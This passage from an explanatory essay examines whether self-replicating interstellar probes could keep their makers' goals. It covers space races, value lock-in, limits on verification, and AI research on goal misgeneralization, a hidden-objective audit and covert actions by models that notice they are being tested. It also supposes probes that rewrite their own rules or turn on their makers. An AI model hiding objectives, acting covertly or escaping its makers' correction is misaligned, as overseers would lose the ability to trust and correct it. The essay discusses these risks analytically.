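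In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) used this formula to study two groups competing from the same starting point. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins, because it can aim a faster probe at every target its rival chooses. The poorer group might win by launching secretly or by collecting more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of the solar system's resources can reach stars 200 light years away in 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years to reach them directly, but only 214 if it first gathered material from nearby stars. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

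Sandberg disagrees with Hanson about how much the winners would use up, because extra resources buy very little speed close to the speed of light. If a group could turn matter entirely into energy and kept a share *f* of its mass as probes, they would travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. To reach 80 per cent of light speed, it could keep 60 per cent of the mass. At 99 per cent, it could keep 14 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent only 4.5 per cent. The last step triples the cost of each probe and shortens the journey by less than 1 per cent. Dust and radiation also limit the speed, however much a group spends. Competitors could therefore reach the practical limit with most of their resources left.

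Longer journeys also give probes fewer generations in which to evolve. In the example with hops of 100 light years, crossing the galaxy takes 1,000 generations, and each is a chance for a faster variant to appear. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has only two or three generations, so most of the variety has to come from the original makers. Whoever wins the race to spread would largely decide what the probes do afterwards. Sandberg warns that if the competitors lose contact before they agree on good rules, they could still waste a great deal.

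### Wiley's test

Wiley thinks people fear intelligent probes partly because of what he calls biological bias, an unexamined belief that computers can't have the full mental abilities of humans. He argues that if nobody can imagine a group of "brilliant and wise humans" spreading through the galaxy like a cancer, people should also dismiss that fear about self-replicating probes. He thinks an intelligent probe would recognise an abnormal copy.

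The test does expose a double standard, since someone who grants that a probe can design a starship should explain why it could not recognise that consuming every planet is a bad idea. But calling a probe "wise" assumes that its goals are good, which is what its makers need to find out. A brilliant probe with a harmful goal would understand what it was doing and would pursue that goal more effectively than a stupid one. It might also regard an offspring that refused to help as the abnormal one.

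Real explorers have not always passed the test either. In 1519 the governor of Cuba withdrew Hernán Cortés's commission to lead an expedition to Mexico, but Cortés sailed anyway. The next year the governor sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers for his conquest of the Aztec Empire. He was certainly capable, and the governor knew him personally, but a probe's makers could not know its distant descendants that well.

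Wiley's test would be fairer if the question were whether people would trust a group of very able strangers who would never have to answer to anyone and could multiply to 100 billion. Some groups might deserve that trust, but nobody could tell which ones from their intelligence alone.

### Adaptable probes and rigid ones

Makers could try to avoid the question of trust by building a probe that follows fixed instructions. Experience with ordinary spacecraft suggests that this would often fail. In November 2023, 46 years after launch, the Voyager 1 probe began to send unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to a failed memory chip and sent commands to move the affected code elsewhere. The commands took about 22 and a half hours to reach the probe. If Voyager had been ten light years away, the correction would have arrived at least twenty years after the fault.

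A factory that grew as slowly as Freitas's seed would have time to stop and wait that long for advice when it met something unfamiliar, but waiting slows the lineage down. Colonists who asked permission from the previous star, 100 light years back, would lose 200 years in every 1,100-year generation and soon fall behind competitors who never asked.

*Survival Strategies*, by the mathematician David Eubanks (2008), describes a dilemma in choosing between adaptable and rigid probes. A probe that builds copies of itself from raw materials also has the means to change its own construction. If it is free to do so, its descendants may evolve into a local ecology before they reach another star, or return to compete with their makers. If its makers prevent such changes, the probe can't cope with conditions they failed to foresee. Eubanks suspects there may be no "sweet spot" between the two, which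 would give a cautious civilization a reason not to build such probes.

He illustrates the need for variety with a game. On each turn, a player may act or pass. Acting on a safe turn adds to the player's lifespan, and acting on a deadly turn ends the game. Suppose every odd turn appears safe, but turn 999 and its odd multiples are deadly. A player who acts on every odd turn dies on turn 999. In a varied population, some players happen to pass on that turn and go on to multiply. A machine without copies can survive only if it learns the hidden rule in time.

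A machine that can learn and rewrite itself might also rewrite its most important rule. Eubanks uses two results about computation to examine whether a check made in advance could exclude this. Turing showed that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial property of what programs compute, so no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary self-modifying probe will keep its rules.

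The theorems rule out a method that can check every program, but Eubanks acknowledges that engineers can often check a particular one. He quotes the leader of a project to build tools that prove programs will terminate, whose aim was for the tools to work on 99.9 per cent of programs written by people. Makers could use only designs that their tools can check, though a design simple enough to check might be too simple to run a mine on an unknown asteroid.

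The most promising compromise would be a probe that is free to change its methods but not its goals. It could then invent a new way to extract copper without reconsidering whether to leave inhabited planets alone. Its goals would have to stay the same while nearly everything else about it changed.

### Keeping goals for a very long time

Value lock-in occurs when an agent preserves its goals so well that they no longer change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make this technologically feasible. They think institutions run by such systems could perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of many different goals, and would probably pursue those goals competently for millions of years, "and plausibly trillions".

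Their case combines digital storage, error correction and copies in many places. Eubanks's mathematics shows how much copies can help. Suppose an archive starts with one copy of its makers' goals, adds one more each year, and replaces any copy it loses. If each copy independently has a 50 per cent chance of being lost in any year, the archive has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the chance of loss is 1 per cent, the archive's chance of lasting forever rises to about 99 per cent. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that destroys all the copies at once, the archive has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Keeping copies around many stars would make such a disaster much less likely.

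A machine has to interpret its goals and act on them, so keeping their description intact is not enough. Present AI systems do not store their goals in a separate file that could stay fixed while the rest of the system learned freely. Whatever goals they have are spread through the same weights as their knowledge and skills, so training that changes one can change the others. A probe could keep an unaltered copy of its original mind and let that copy approve or reject every later change, but the copy would have to judge situations and ideas it had never met, perhaps on the advice of the newer version it was supposed to be checking.

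A proponent of lock-in admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, had criticised it. The paper by Finnveden and colleagues gives a fuller argument, but no one has run an intelligent digital system for even a century. There is much stronger evidence that goals can be stored than that a learning machine can be made to follow them.

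If lock-in works, it preserves mistakes in the probes' goals along with good intentions. Suppose makers program their probes to leave alone any planet that sends out radio signals and to use the rest for raw material. Although the rule is meant to protect other civilizations, a probe that arrived in 1600 would have started mining Earth, because humans only began sending out radio signals about a century ago. A lineage with perfectly stable goals would do the same on every inhabited planet without radio.

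Random drift is more likely to make a probe's goals worse or useless than to correct them. Deliberate revision might help, but somebody would have to decide which revisions were improvements. If the probes decide, the makers have to trust the probes' judgement. If only messages from home can change the goals, a probe 10,000 light years away would wait 20,000 years for an answer to any question it sent.

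### What makers could check before launch

A purpose-built interstellar probe can be dangerous. A 10-tonne probe that hit a planet at 12 per cent of the speed of light would release as much energy as about 1,500 megatons of TNT. But its makers can list what it is able to do, and most of those abilities don't depend on its goals.

| | Purpose-built probe | Versatile self-replicating probe |
|---|---|---|
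| What it can build | Nothing, or a few known items | Mines, factories, rockets and whatever else it can design |
| What tests can cover | Its planned tasks and likely faults | A small sample of the situations it may meet |
| How much its goals matter | Little, because it has few options | A great deal, because they decide what it builds |
| How many machines a flaw can affect | Those the makers launched | All later copies that inherit it |
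| How makers can limit the harm | Leave out dangerous tools and choose a safe path | Rely on its goals and on limits that it has to maintain itself |

The replicator could not be built without dangerous tools, because to reproduce at another star it must at least be able to mine, run factories and build a ship that can reach the next star.

Makers would therefore need to check the probes' goals, and experiments with AI systems show how hard this is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the program often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Nobody could tell from its perfect performance in training whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. Similarly, a probe that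 behaved well in the solar system could turn out to have learned the wrong goal when it reached another star.

People testing whether a system can be trusted do better if they can look inside it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A probe's makers would have full access to it before launch, but no outside team could inspect its descendants once they had reached other stars and rewritten themselves.

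Training can also reduce bad behaviour without eliminating it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a new kind of training had cut one model's rate of covert actions in tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. These experiments involved chatbots and game-playing systems, which are far simpler than an AI able to run an interstellar factory, so the results may understate how hard it would be to make such an AI trustworthy. But better methods for examining AI systems could make this easier long before anyone can build such a probe.

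Testing alone could not show that a probe was reliable enough. If a machine passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its makers can be 95 per cent sure that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million successful tests would show only that it fails less than about three times in a million. A galaxy of probes would need a failure rate of 10^-13 per copying, and confirming that would take about 30 trillion tests in conditions like those around other stars. The makers would have to rely mainly on understanding how the machine works, which is much easier for a simple probe than for a versatile one.

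Makers with vast resources could explore the galaxy without this problem. With Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors and launchers, they would need only about 12 minutes to launch 100 billion one-tonne, purpose-built probes, each of which would fly past a different star at a tenth of the speed of light. The makers would still need self-replicating machines to take Mercury apart, but those would work less than 15 light minutes from Earth, where people could correct them. The probes could photograph a planet and report home, but they could not settle it or defend a claim to it. Anyone who wanted lasting influence around other stars would have to send a machine that could build things there without supervision.
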